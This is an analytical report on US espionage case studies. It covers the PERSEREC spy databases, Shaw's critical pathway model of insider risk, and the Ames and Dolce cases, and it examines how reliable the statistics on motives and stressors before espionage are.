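# Behavioral warning signs before espionage: what US case studies show, and whether they would appear in insiders persuaded by an AI

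## How American spies have been studied

The study of Americans who spy against their own country is a small field, and the US government has done much of the research. Researchers collect the life histories of spies who were caught and look for warning signs, which are facts or behaviors that others could have observed beforehand and that seem to raise the chance of betrayal. The largest collection described here covers 209 people who began spying between 1947 and 2015. Most were insiders, people with authorized access to an organization's information, systems or premises.

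These studies cover people who acted on their own or were drawn in by another person. Whether an insider persuaded by an AI system through conversation would show the same signs is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the older studies measured and how well they measured it.

### Clearances, leaks and volunteers

The US government grants a security clearance after investigating a person's background and deciding that it can trust them with classified information. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some Top Secret holders also get access to "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence material under tighter control. Officials judge applicants under the 13 headings of the Adjudicative Guidelines, which include foreign influence, financial considerations, drug involvement and the handling of protected information. To see particular classified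 information, a clearance holder also needs a grant of access and a need to know that information.

Of the 209 spies in Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), 62 held no security clearance when they began spying. Twenty-one of them worked with an accomplice who had access, ten relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs, and sixteen passed unclassified information. Passing unclassified information can still be espionage because the main espionage statutes, which date from 1917, before the United States had a standard classification system, protect "national defense information" whether or not anyone has marked it classified.

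In classic espionage, a person passes controlled national security information to a foreign government. A leaker discloses it without authorization to the press, a publisher or an online audience instead. The theft can look the same in both cases, and prosecutors have used the same statutes for both. Classic espionage accounts for 186 of Herbig's 209 people, including seven leakers whom the coders put in both categories.

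Spies can also be divided into volunteers, who offer material to a recipient, and recruits, whom a recipient approaches. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) describes a clear case of volunteering. William Kampiles, a 23-year-old CIA trainee, resigned in 1977 after a poor evaluation, took the manual for a reconnaissance satellite with him, and sold it to a Soviet military attaché in Greece for $3,000. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, was a recruit. A businessman named Tai Shen Kuo befriended him, took him to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas, and only then began asking for documents. Kuo told Bergersen that the material was going to Taiwan, but it went to Kuo's handler in China, who directed Kuo's spying on the recipient's behalf.

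Herbig could classify 207 of the 209 people as volunteers (120) or recruits (87). Foreign intelligence services brought in 57 of the recruits, and friends or relatives brought in the other 30.

### The PERSEREC database

In 1985 US authorities arrested eleven Americans for espionage, a record for a single year. One of them was John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for about two decades. A commission under General Richard Stilwell reviewed the Defense Department's security practices and found very little research to guide it. In 1986 the department followed the commission's recommendation and founded the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) to do behavioral research on how the department vets and supervises people with access to secrets.

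PERSEREC created a database of American spies and has published four unclassified reports from it. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) started from more than 150 possible cases and kept 117, recording 56 variables for each. The database grew to 150 people in Herbig and Wiskoff's 2002 report, 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), and 209 in the 2017 report.

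The rules for inclusion cover more than people convicted of espionage. They also cover people who died before trial, pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, defected, or received immunity, as long as there is clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage. They exclude people who only kept classified documents at home, with no sign that they meant to pass them on. Herbig left out Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists documents on US surveillance in 2013, because no court had tried or convicted him, although the rules allow the inclusion of defectors who were never prosecuted.

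The researchers relied mostly on open sources: newspapers, magazines, biographies, and published case histories. They checked classified investigative files for some missing details but kept the database largely unclassified so that they could publish from it. Over the years, several coders used a detailed codebook to record each spy's life as variables such as age, clearance level, motive, and length of espionage. Herbig considers 209 cases too few for more sophisticated analysis and therefore reports only simple counts and percentages.

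The first two reports mainly compared kinds of spies, such as military and civilian. From 2008, Herbig grouped spies by whether they began in 1947 to 1979, 1980 to 1989, or 1990 onward. This grouping makes trends easy to see, but some of them may reflect changes in prosecution more than changes in spies. A secret 1954 agreement let the CIA alone decide whether to refer its employees to the Justice Department for suspected crimes, and for years officials generally preferred to ease a spy out quietly. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. The Carter administration then began to prosecute, and new laws in 1978 and 1980 made it easier to do so without exposing secrets in court. Herbig and Wiskoff point out that these changes explain part of the threefold rise in public cases during the 1980s.

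The types of cases have also changed. About 95% involved classic espionage in the first two periods, compared with 78% after 1990. The share fell because prosecutors brought more cases against leakers, unregistered foreign agents and violators of export controls, and the database includes many of them. The same cohort now includes a retired physics professor who shared export-restricted drone research with foreign graduate students and people who sold war plans.

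### A second count, and interviews in prison

Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), also at PERSEREC, built a narrower and more careful dataset in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*. Exfiltration means taking material out of an authorized place without permission, whether or not the taker passes it on. The dataset covers the 83 people who took something the Defense Department owned or created, were arrested after November 19, 1985 (the date of the Stilwell report), and were convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017.

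Two trained researchers coded each case independently on 392 variables. They compared their answers and went back to the sources where their answers differed. If they still disagreed, a third researcher decided. This guards against relying on one coder's individual judgment, but it cannot correct errors or gaps in the newspaper coverage.

Jaros and colleagues also looked for behavior before arrest much more systematically. They broke the 13 Adjudicative Guidelines into 75 specific factors and checked every person against each one. They added ten variables from behavioral threat assessment, a method first developed to prevent violence, which looks for worrying talk, interests, planning, life events and concerned bystanders. Demographics were little use. Seventy-nine of the 83 people were men, but beyond that the researchers found no profile of the likely offender. An Air Force study of 23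 cases had concluded much the same in 1988.

The dataset includes people who do not fit the usual picture of a spy and a buyer. Forty-seven people volunteered, 24 were recruited, and 28 dealt at some point with an undercover agent or informant in a sting. These categories can overlap. Seven people fit none of them, because they took material but there is no record that they tried to give it to anyone.

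For Project Slammer, interviewers from several agencies spoke with convicted spies, often in prison, and with some of their friends, coworkers and relatives between 1983 and 1998. They asked a long list of questions and gave many of the spies psychological tests. In principle, this could reveal things that newspapers would not print, such as what a person was thinking in the weeks before the first contact.

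Slammer was poorly executed. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, the questions, the number of questions and the conditions varied between interviews, and the project never defined its terms rigorously. The government suspended it. This is a loss, because Herbig still described interviews with a validated set of questions as the preferred way to study when and why people decide to spy. Researchers can use Slammer to help decide what to look for, but it is weak evidence of how often anything occurred.

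### Why they did it

The best-known trend in the PERSEREC reports is the decline of money as a motive. In the 2017 report, the figure for money is 41% in the first cohort, 45% in the second and 28% since 1990. Divided loyalties is the next most common motive since 1990, at 22%. It means putting another country or cause before the United States, and it covers loyalty to Communism and terrorist movements as well as to foreign governments.

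These percentages are easy to misread. Herbig's executive summary words them as shares of people, but the underlying table gives shares of all the motives that coders recorded. One person could have several, and recent spies had more of them: 134 motives for 67 people, against 100 motives for 68 people in the first cohort. When coders record more motives per person, the share belonging to money shrinks even if just as many people wanted money. Counted by person, Herbig's figures look like this:

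| Motive, at any strength | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| Divided loyalties | 17 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 30 (45%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (25%) | 22 (30%) | 20 (30%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (9%) | 12 (16%) | 22 (33%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (3%) | 7 (9%) | 18 (27%) |
| Thrills | 10 (15%) | 10 (14%) | 5 (7%) |
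| Coercion | 7 (10%) | 2 (3%) | 2 (3%) |

More than half of recent spies still wanted money, not far below the early Cold War figure. The 1980s look like the exception, with many young enlisted men trying and failing to sell secrets. But the number motivated only by money fell sharply, from 26 in the 1980s to seven since 1990. Divided loyalties and ingratiation (spying to please or help someone) both became much more common as motives.

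Even the ranking of motives is tentative, because the numbers are so small that a few dozen new cases can reverse it. In 2002 Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that money was becoming more dominant over time. In 2008 Herbig reported that it was no longer the primary motive. Among post-1990 spies with a single motive, one person had acted for money, while 57% had acted from divided loyalties. By 2017 the post-1990 group had grown from 37 people to 67, and money was again the primary motive.

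Coding motives is also partly guesswork. Coders ranked each person's motives as primary, secondary or tertiary from written accounts, which Herbig calls a subjective judgment, and spies tend to describe their reasons more favorably once caught. The two datasets divide motives differently. Jaros and colleagues separate ideology (25 people) from divided loyalty between two countries (9 people), while Herbig combines them. They also found that money was the most common motive, in 40 of the 79 cases where they could identify one.

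### What the newspapers left out

The largest weakness of all this work is missing information. For example, Herbig lists 19 of the 209 people (9%) as having separated or divorced in the six months before they began spying. If no published account mentioned a person's separation or divorce, that person still counts toward the 209 but not toward the 19. The 9% is therefore a minimum, and the true share could be a good deal higher.

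Most of the percentages about private troubles are minimums because they count only confirmed cases. Wood and Wiskoff recorded heavy drinking, illegal drug use or foreign relatives only where they had definitive information, and warned that more people may have belonged in those groups. In the 2019 project, Jaros and colleagues could not establish marital status for 42 of their 83 people. They entered "No Children" where nothing indicated that a person had children, so their count of 58 childless people is a maximum.

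Some percentages exclude unknown cases from the base instead, and these can be too high or too low. Herbig's finding that recent spies are better educated is based on 40 of the 67 people in the cohort. Thirteen of the 27 left out were naturalized citizens who may have gone to school abroad, where records are harder to trace.

Hindsight probably inflates some of the figures. Journalists usually write about a spy after the arrest, when an old debt or a quarrel with a supervisor starts to look significant, and they don't write similar profiles of the spy's coworkers.

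There are better records than the open sources. Alongside the 2008 report, PERSEREC produced a companion study to learn whether secret files would add anything important to the open sources, but the study was classified Secret. Jaros and colleagues recommended checking their findings against personnel files, investigative files and trial transcripts, and expected the results to go only to restricted audiences.

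## The critical pathway model, step by step

The PERSEREC databases record facts about spies one variable at a time. The critical pathway model, which the psychologist Eric Shaw has developed over about twenty years, arranges such facts into a sequence. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a person who brings certain weaknesses to a job, comes under stress, and starts to behave in ways that worry other people. The organization responds poorly, and the person then prepares and commits a hostile act, which can be espionage, a leak, sabotage or violence.

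Shaw and Sellers argue that the risk rises as these factors accumulate, and that they tend to appear in roughly this order. Very few employees have all of them, and even those who do can leave the path if something in their lives improves or the organization handles them well. The evidence for the order is thin. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished analysis from 2010, and later in the same article they list the order as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

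*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) traces the model to ten detailed cases of insiders in companies that run critical infrastructure, not to cases of spies. Most of the ten involved attacks on computer systems. People who sabotage an employer's computers are often angry former employees, so it is worth checking how well the model fits a spy.

Aldrich Ames is a good case to check the model on because the records are much fuller than the newspaper stories behind most of the PERSEREC cases, although they too date from after the arrest. Ames was a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. He died in prison in January 2026, according to *Aldrich Ames and Me* by Colin Thompson, a former colleague. The CIA Inspector General's team interviewed more than 300 people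 about the case. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) draws on that investigation and on the committee chairman's own interview with Ames.

### Predispositions

A predisposition is a lasting trait or history that a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers include medical and psychiatric conditions that affect judgment, such as alcoholism and depression. They also include personality traits that make it hard to get along with others, a record of breaking rules, ties to people with hostile or compromising interests, and travel that may point to such ties. John Walker's record of breaking rules, for instance, included burgling a gas station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military.

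Such things could lead toward betrayal in several ways. A person with poor judgment may not foresee the consequences of an act, someone who has broken rules before may find it easier to do so again, and a risky acquaintance may become a buyer of secrets. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, said that police corruption in two generations of his family "really lowered the bar" for him.

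The categories are very wide, though. Shaw and Sellers allow any contact with a risky group before employment to count, even if the person's profession explains it, and they treat immigration from some areas as a potential indicator. Many linguists, former diplomats and immigrants would therefore count as having a predisposition when they start work.

The figures on alcohol are also hard to interpret. Shaw and Sellers report that 20 of 24 convicted spies in one study had difficulties with alcohol. But nine of the 24 drank more while they were spying, so the espionage may have caused some of the drinking. The figures also lack a comparison with colleagues who did not spy. The CIA Inspector General accepted that alcohol may play some part in a decision to spy, because it weakens judgment and inhibition. But he concluded that drinking cannot predict espionage, because so few of the many Americans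 who drink too much become spies.

Shaw and Sellers agree that only a small minority of people with these characteristics go on to harm their organizations. In their model, someone with predispositions who never comes under further stress should stay at the start of the path. They also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts." This claim is hard to test when researchers start looking for abnormality after an arrest.

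Ames had several predispositions. His father, who also worked for the CIA, was seriously dependent on alcohol. In 1961 Ames and a friend, both drunk, took a delivery bicycle from a liquor store, and police let them go with a reprimand. He told the CIA about this when he joined in 1962. Police arrested him for intoxication that April, for speeding in 1963 and for reckless driving in 1965. Before he trained as an operations officer, a job that involves recruiting and managing foreign agents, a CIA psychological assessment described him as a loner and placed him low on the qualities the work required.

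None of this does much to predict whether or when Ames would spy. He did well in training, and from 1976 to 1981 he received the best evaluations of his career while handling two important Soviet sources in New York. He had worked full time for the CIA for more than twenty years before he approached the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

### Stressors and the trigger

Shaw and Sellers define a stressor as any event, good or bad, that changes a person's responsibilities and takes effort to adjust to. They divide stressors into personal, professional and financial ones. Everyone has stressors, but Shaw and Sellers expect people with predispositions to cope worse and to become disgruntled or break rules. They borrow part of this reasoning from general strain theory, a criminological account of how hardship can lead to crime. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian convicted of espionage, lost his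 mother suddenly and then spent about three years caring for his wife, who was dying of cancer. He said he did most of his spying during that time.

The 2015 article contains little about what relieves the pressure. Shaw and colleagues have since suggested resilience, a close relationship, financial advice, treatment for drinking, and a supervisor who offers help while setting limits. They do not yet know how much any of these helps.

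Ames's troubles in the two years before he spied were mostly about money and his marriage. He separated from his first wife in October 1983. He agreed to pay her $12,600 over 42 months and took on $33,350 of credit card and other debts. Two months after the separation, Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat he had met in Mexico City, moved in with him, and his spending rose. His wife filed for divorce in September 1984. Ames said he first thought about espionage between December 1984 and February 1985. He later told the committee's chairman that he had been overreacting and that "it was not a truly desperate situation."

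Ames's career fits the model less neatly, because he received no bad review just before he approached the KGB. In 1972 his superiors in Turkey judged him unsuited to field work, and he considered leaving the CIA. His evaluations in Mexico City, where he served from 1981 to 1983, were unenthusiastic. But in the job he held when he approached the KGB, his supervisor rated him above average. That rating may have been generous, since the CIA Inspector General reports that Ames ranked near the bottom quarter of officers at his grade at about that time.

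A crisis builds up over months or years, and a trigger is the last event that turns a person already in difficulty toward espionage. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017) describes a case with both. Jeffrey Carney was an Air Force linguist in West Berlin with a violent family background. By 1983 he was bitter about a visit home and humiliated because the Air Force had withdrawn his certification as an instructor. One night, after everyone he asked had refused to go out with him, he was drinking alone and thinking about suicide when he happened to read about a Taiwanese pilot who had defected to China and received a parade and money. He took a taxi to the border crossing and offered himself to the East Germans, who sent him back to spy.

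Ames had no comparably clear trigger for a manager to notice. His debts and divorce built up over more than a year, and he first thought of espionage at least two months after his wife filed for divorce.

### Concerning behavior and the organization's response

In Shaw and Sellers's model, any predisposition that shows itself during employment counts as a concerning behavior. So do security violations, unreported foreign contacts or travel, financial misconduct and troubling messages to coworkers. The two stages are therefore distinguished partly by timing, since a drinking problem that counts as a predisposition before someone starts work becomes a concerning behavior if it continues on the job.

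These behaviors matter because managers can see them and act. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of attacks on computer systems in which 80% of the offenders had already come to their employer's attention for problems such as lateness, absence, arguments or security violations. These problems are common in ordinary workplaces, so the organization's response is an important part of the model.

Managers can go wrong by doing nothing, which leaves a troubled person with full access, or by acting so harshly that they create a new grievance. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company fired him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said he did it because security staff had been rude to him and humiliated him. A careful inquiry and a response that considered his state of mind might have prevented the attack. Managers often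 lack the information to respond this way, because privacy rules limit sharing, different offices hold different facts, and coworkers are reluctant to report concerns that could damage someone's career.

The CIA mostly did too little about Ames's conduct. Security staff had to help him home from a Christmas party in 1973, but their memo seems never to have reached his supervisors. In 1976 he left a briefcase of classified papers on a New York subway train and apparently received only a verbal reprimand. In Mexico City he got into a drunken argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception, and after a traffic accident he was too drunk to answer the police. He also broke the rules by not reporting his relationship with Casas, which some of his colleagues knew about.

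After the argument with the Cuban official, one of Ames's supervisors asked headquarters to assess him for alcohol abuse. The medical office had not asked for his records, and Ames denied having a problem at his only counseling session. Nobody told his next supervisors about any of this. In September 1983 the CIA put him in charge of a counterintelligence branch, where he could see the agency's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide.

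The following year the counterintelligence staff recommended moving Ames to a less sensitive job because he planned to marry a foreign national. The head of operations agreed, but there is no record that anyone acted on the recommendation. Moving him was probably the best chance to prevent the damage, and it did not require anyone to judge that he was dangerous.

Some managers later said that heavy drinking was common in the directorate and that other officers were worse. But the Senate committee called the CIA "excessively tolerant of serious personal and professional misconduct", according to *Ames Case* in The Moscow Times.

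### Preparing and acting

Insiders usually prepare before they act. Shaw and Sellers say this preparation can include research, recruiting helpers, acquiring skills or equipment, rehearsing, testing access and covering tracks. Other people may notice some of this, and a report or a loss of access could still stop the act. But in the study of attacks on financial companies that they cite, the planning was noticeable in only 37% of cases. In 31%, someone else, most often a coworker, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities.

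Ames hardly needed to prepare, because his job gave him cover. From March 1984 he met Soviet embassy officials to assess them as possible sources, and the CIA and the FBI approved the meetings. On April 16, 1985, he walked into the embassy, supposedly to see one of these officials, and gave the duty officer an envelope for the senior KGB officer. The envelope contained details of two or three CIA cases, a page from a staff directory with his own name highlighted, and a request for $50,000. Ames believed that the KGB already controlled the sources in those cases, so he thought he was selling nothing of value. He received the cash on May 17.

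The payment roughly matched what Ames owed, and he had planned to stop there. On June 13, without prompting from the KGB or a promise of more money, he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important Soviet sources working for the CIA and FBI. He told the committee's chairman that he was still puzzled about why he went on. He mentioned fear, because he had crossed a line and could not go back, and the thought of having as much money as he could ever use. He also wanted to remove sources who might expose him. The critical pathway ends at the hostile act, so it has no stage for this second decision, which did far more harm than the first.

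Ames's sudden wealth, probably the best-known warning sign in the case, also came after he began spying. In Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989, colleagues talked about his spending, and one knew that he and Casas, by then his wife, had telephone bills of $5,000 a month. Ames let people believe that she came from a rich family. The security officer in Rome raised his spending and drinking with the senior CIA officer there, but nobody recorded either in his files. After returning to Washington, Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house, though his salary was less than $70,000.

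A CIA employee reported Ames's new lifestyle in November 1989, while a small team was looking for the cause of the agency's Soviet losses. A financial inquiry turned up several large cash transactions, which did not seem especially significant at the time. The inquiry then stalled for almost a year because the one officer able to do the work had other duties. In 1991 a thorough background investigation raised more questions about Ames's spending, but nobody gave the results to the polygraph examiners, and he passed his test that April. The CIA returned to his finances in March 1992. In August investigators found that his bank deposits coincided with his meetings with a Soviet official in 1985.

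The CIA Inspector General estimated that the understaffed financial inquiry alone delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years. He also identified more than a dozen officials who had ignored warnings or overlooked complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Officials Are Criticized in Report on Ames Spy Case* (1994). The warning signs were not enough on their own to identify Ames. The newspaper's *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* credits a former Communist intelligence officer with information that let the FBI focus on him in May 1993.

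The search also found similar signs in many other people. In 1988 the CIA investigated a different officer from the same division who was spending far more than his salary and had trouble with polygraph tests. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, and the case took up much of the only investigator's time for a year. In a related inquiry, the investigator had reviewed 90 employees and identified ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out.

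### Feedback loops and recruiters

The 2006 comparison by Band and colleagues was a joint project of PERSEREC and Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers wanted to know whether one framework could cover both computer sabotage and espionage. They used 30 sabotage cases and nine espionage cases in which the spies had used computers, and made six observations:

1. Most saboteurs and spies had predispositions in common.
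2. In most cases stressful events, including sanctions by the organization, contributed to the act.
3. Concerning behaviors were often observable before and during it.
4. Many insiders took technical actions that could have alerted the organization.
5. Many organizations ignored rule violations or failed to detect them.
6. Weak physical and electronic access controls made both crimes easier.

Most of this agrees with Shaw and Sellers, but it is not independent support, because Shaw was also a researcher on the 2006 project. The main additions are technical traces and access controls. Access controls mattered for Ames, who carried bags of documents out of headquarters because he knew the CIA no longer inspected employees' packages.

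Band and colleagues also replaced the one-way path with feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause. In their diagrams, one kind of arrow joins variables that rise and fall together, and another joins variables that move in opposite directions. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, misconduct may bring a sanction, which adds stress that leads to more misconduct. A balancing loop moves the variables back toward a stable level, as when an employee stops the misconduct because of a warning.

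This explains how the same sanction could help with one employee and make another more dangerous, but a manager cannot use it to predict which will happen. Band and colleagues call their models descriptive. They had to infer some of the causes, and they checked the models against largely the same cases they had used to build them.

Wilder's account has three conditions: a dysfunctional personality, a state of crisis, and an easy opportunity. She limits it to spies who act mainly out of self-interest. Like Shaw and Sellers, she thinks that most people with difficult personalities never betray anyone, and that a crisis leads some of them to do so. She argues that a person in crisis can focus so narrowly on the immediate problem that they stop thinking about lasting consequences. Good judgment, self-control and a healthy conscience offer some protection. Difficult people also tend to have more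 crises, and each crisis makes their worst traits more pronounced.

The accounts differ in how the parts combine. Shaw and Sellers say that risk accumulates, so a person could be at high risk without every factor. Wilder describes all three conditions as essential. But she also says the crisis can be entirely private, which makes her account harder to use as a warning system and harder to disprove. For example, Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who volunteered to spy for Russia in 1994, had a successful career and a comfortable income. His crisis was humiliation at having no savings and being unable to give his children a richer life.

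Wilder also gives the recipient of the secrets a much larger role. She takes opportunity to mean both access to secrets and an interested customer, who may exploit the insider's weaknesses or deliberately make a crisis worse. Sharon Scranage, a CIA secretary in Africa, had consistently good performance reports. Soon after she arrived, a man drew her into an affair, used affection and threats to get information from her, and turned her against her senior manager. In Shaw and Sellers's model, he would appear only as a risky contact.

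Ames volunteered, but conversation had also influenced him. He told the Inspector General's investigators that several barriers had come down before he acted: he could meet Soviet officials with approval, he did not expect a polygraph soon, and he believed that other people's rules did not apply to him. He had also lost respect for the CIA's work through long discussions with Soviet officials. In New York he had lunched every couple of weeks for about three years with the local representative of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, and said he had learned a great deal from him indirectly. The critical pathway includes unreported contacts, but it has no obvious place for a change of mind that comes about through approved ones.

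### Later changes to the model

In a later overview, Shaw describes several additions to the model, many of which came from the more than 2,000 practitioners trained in it. Organizational stressors now include mergers, redundancies and changes of leadership. Community stressors, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, affect whole populations. This category includes social identity stress, which arises when an employee's values conflict with the organization's. Shaw's example is anger about public health measures at work during the pandemic.

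These additions make the model more realistic, but they may not make it better at finding a particular insider. A merger or a pandemic affects thousands of employees at once, so it doesn't help identify who is at risk unless some react very differently from the rest. Social identity stress may be more useful, because it can explain why someone with no debts or divorce turns against an employer. But looking for it could also make managers suspicious of ordinary disagreement, and Shaw warns that they may increase the risk by overreacting to harmless associations.

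Shaw has also added immaturity to the predispositions, in which he includes naivety and gullibility, with Scranage as the example of gullibility. This addition partly covers people whom a recruiter manipulates. He no longer assumes that therapy lowers the risk, because in many cases it did not prevent the espionage. He also suggests that suicidal thoughts may sometimes precede espionage, as they did for Carney. He presents all these changes as useful hypotheses.

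The order of the stages is also less strict now. Shaw and colleagues now say that stressors and poor organizational responses can come at any point, even before employment if an organization fails to screen out an unsuitable applicant. They mostly add the factors together to produce a score, but they do not know whether the real risk rises steadily or jumps at some threshold. Tests of these scores are still at an early stage.

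Disgruntlement has a special place in the model. Shaw defines it as levels of anger, blame and feelings of victimization that differ significantly from those of a person's peers. He and his colleagues now stress that it marks only some insiders, and they cite Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant who sold war plans, as a spy who was not disgruntled. Yet they also say they have rarely found a greedy or ideological insider who had not become disgruntled at work, especially once they looked beyond the obvious facts. Someone who looks hard enough can find a grievance in almost any career, so this finding is weak evidence that disgruntlement came first. Shaw and his colleagues also accept that some insiders, such as Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, keep their lives in order and give few signs.

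## Crises, grievances and money troubles before the first act

PERSEREC has counted stressors, such as a divorce or trouble at work, in both of its main datasets. Herbig looked for personal troubles and changes in the six months before each of the 209 people in the database began spying. One person can appear in several rows of this table:

| In the six months before spying began | People | Share of 209 |
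|---|---|---|
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Greed, according to others | 36 | 17% |
| Irresponsibility with money | 22 | 11% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Move to a new place | 13 | 6% |
| Engagement or marriage | 11 | 5% |
| New partner | 10 | 5% |
| Living apart from a partner | 8 | 4% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |
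| Diagnosis of a terminal illness | 5 | 2% |

Debt is by far the most common trouble. Most of the other rows concern marriage and family, and some cover happy events, such as a wedding. The three rows about money depend on other people noticing and reporting something.

Herbig also recorded what seemed to trigger the spying. Sixteen people (8%) had an immediate financial crisis, and another 16 entries (8%) were for a conflict at work or with another person. Five people had just separated or divorced, and two faced a threat to themselves or their families. These add up to at most 39 people, so at least 170 of the 209 have no recorded trigger. Many of them may still have had one, because newspapers would rarely hear about something like Herbig's example of a lawyer's bill that arrives during a divorce.

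Jaros and colleagues counted an event only if it seemed to have helped bring about the decision to take material. They found a work-related event in 20 of their 83 cases (24%), a marriage or relationship event in eight (10%), a personal loss, such as a death or a bankruptcy, in four (5%), and an event involving children, such as losing custody, in none. A divorce that seemed unrelated to the theft didn't count, so these figures should be lower than Herbig's. Coders also had to judge what caused a decision, usually from press reports written after the arrest.

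When the PERSEREC database held 150 people, coders found that 41 of them (27%) had gone through a bereavement, a marital upset, a new relationship or a move shortly before their first attempt at espionage. The researchers thought many of the other 109 had probably had a similar experience, because most people do in any eight-month period. If so, the true share is well above 27%, but these events are also less useful as warning signs, because colleagues who never spied would have had them too.

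### Thomas Dolce's bereavements

It can be hard to tell whether a crisis came before the spying, even from the spy's own account. Thomas Dolce, the Army civilian who did most of his spying while his wife was dying of cancer, gave at least 40 Secret documents to South African military attachés between 1979 and 1983. In the version of his account that Shaw and Sellers quote, he says he was "a real mess for about three years" and goes straight on to his mother's sudden death.

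Fischer's *Espionage*, an article for people who train government employees in security, quotes the same interview at greater length. In the longer version, the three bad years came before the death of Dolce's mother. He had been seeing a psychiatrist and taking heavy medication, and he had stayed in the psychiatric wing of a hospital three or four times. He began spying roughly two years later. His mother died at about that time, but he was not sure whether it was shortly before or shortly after he started.

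His wife's cancer diagnosis came about a year after his mother's death, so he was almost certainly spying already. Her illness may have made him spy more, but it can't explain why he started. Under Herbig's six-month rule it would not count, and his mother's death would count only if it came before he started spying. The clearest precursor is his psychiatric history, which Shaw and Sellers's terms make a predisposition, not a stressor.

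Dolce also had a political reason. He took no money, and he said he supported South Africa's long-term interests and intended to live there. His grief could still be relevant, since a person under strain may act on a sympathy he would otherwise have kept to himself. But Dolce told his interviewers that he had come to appreciate the effect of his mother's death more in the year before the interview, long after the spying had ended, so his account is partly a later interpretation.

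### Grievances at work

Jaros and colleagues found that trouble at work was the most common life event behind the decision. Their examples include losing a clearance, being demoted and being refused leave. Revenge was a motive for 13 people, and another 13 wanted to improve their future careers.

Herbig's figure for conflict as a trigger is much lower, at 8%, but it covers only the final event before the spying and combines quarrels at work with private ones. The table of troubles has no row for a demotion or a bad review. Disgruntlement as a motive is a better comparison, because PERSEREC's coders used the word almost entirely for resentment at work or disappointment with a career. They applied it to 59 of the 209 people (28%), close to the 24% with a work-related event in the smaller study. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a grievance at work played some part in at least roughly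 a quarter of cases.

Grievances seem to matter more for volunteers than for recruits. When the database held 150 people, 43 volunteers had more than one motive, and 28 of those 43 were disgruntled. This makes sense, because a volunteer has to motivate himself, while a recruit may have no grievance until a recruiter encourages one.

A grievance can also last much longer than six months. The Air Force discharged Sergeant Allen Davies for poor performance in 1984, and he went to work for a defense contractor in California. Two years later he contacted the Soviet consulate in San Francisco and offered information about Air Force reconnaissance. He said he wanted revenge because the Air Force had treated him unfairly. A manager at his new employer who looked only for recent setbacks would have missed this grievance.

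Shaw and Sellers cite much higher figures from an analysis in which 78% of insiders had at least one negative event at work before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over controlled or classified information. Such events include a poor performance review, problems with colleagues and a stressful work environment. If these figures held up, almost all spies would have had trouble at work first.

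However, they are weak evidence. They come from the same unpublished 2010 manuscript that Shaw and Sellers cite for the order of the stages in their model. Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it and described it as preliminary in the title. Shaw and Sellers do not say how many cases it covered or how long before the first contact Weaver looked. Over a long enough career, nearly everyone has a poor review or a difficult colleague, and a large part of any workforce could be said to have a "stressful work environment".

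The rise from 78% to 92% is also less meaningful than it looks, because the share of people who have had at least one bad event can only grow over time. A later cutoff will produce a higher figure even if nothing at work is getting worse. Some of the later events may result from the spying, since a person secretly in touch with a foreign government may work badly or quarrel more.

The 24% and 78% figures differ mostly because the studies used different definitions. Jaros and colleagues counted an event only if there was some sign that it had contributed to the decision to spy, while Weaver's figures include events that simply came before it. Neither study had a comparison group of employees who did not spy, which is a bigger problem when the definition is looser.

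### Debt or greed

Money was the most common motive in both PERSEREC datasets, but the researchers disagree about why people wanted it. Herbig recorded trouble with debt for 68 people and greed for 36. Jaros and colleagues found that only 21 of their 83 people (25%) showed any behavior that matched the Adjudicative Guideline on financial considerations, and concluded that the financial motive seemed to come from greed, not debt.

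The answer matters in practice because investigators can check records of debt, and employers can offer help with it. A wish for more money is much harder to see, and it is common.

The underlying figures are closer than the conclusions. Of the 21 people, nine were unable or unwilling to pay their debts, seven had debts from careless spending, and seven had a history of missing payments. Seven had committed financial deception, such as fraud, and eight had unexplained wealth, which usually shows up only after the spying has begun. These groups overlap, so between nine and 21 people had debt problems, or 11% to 25% of the sample, compared with Herbig's 33%.

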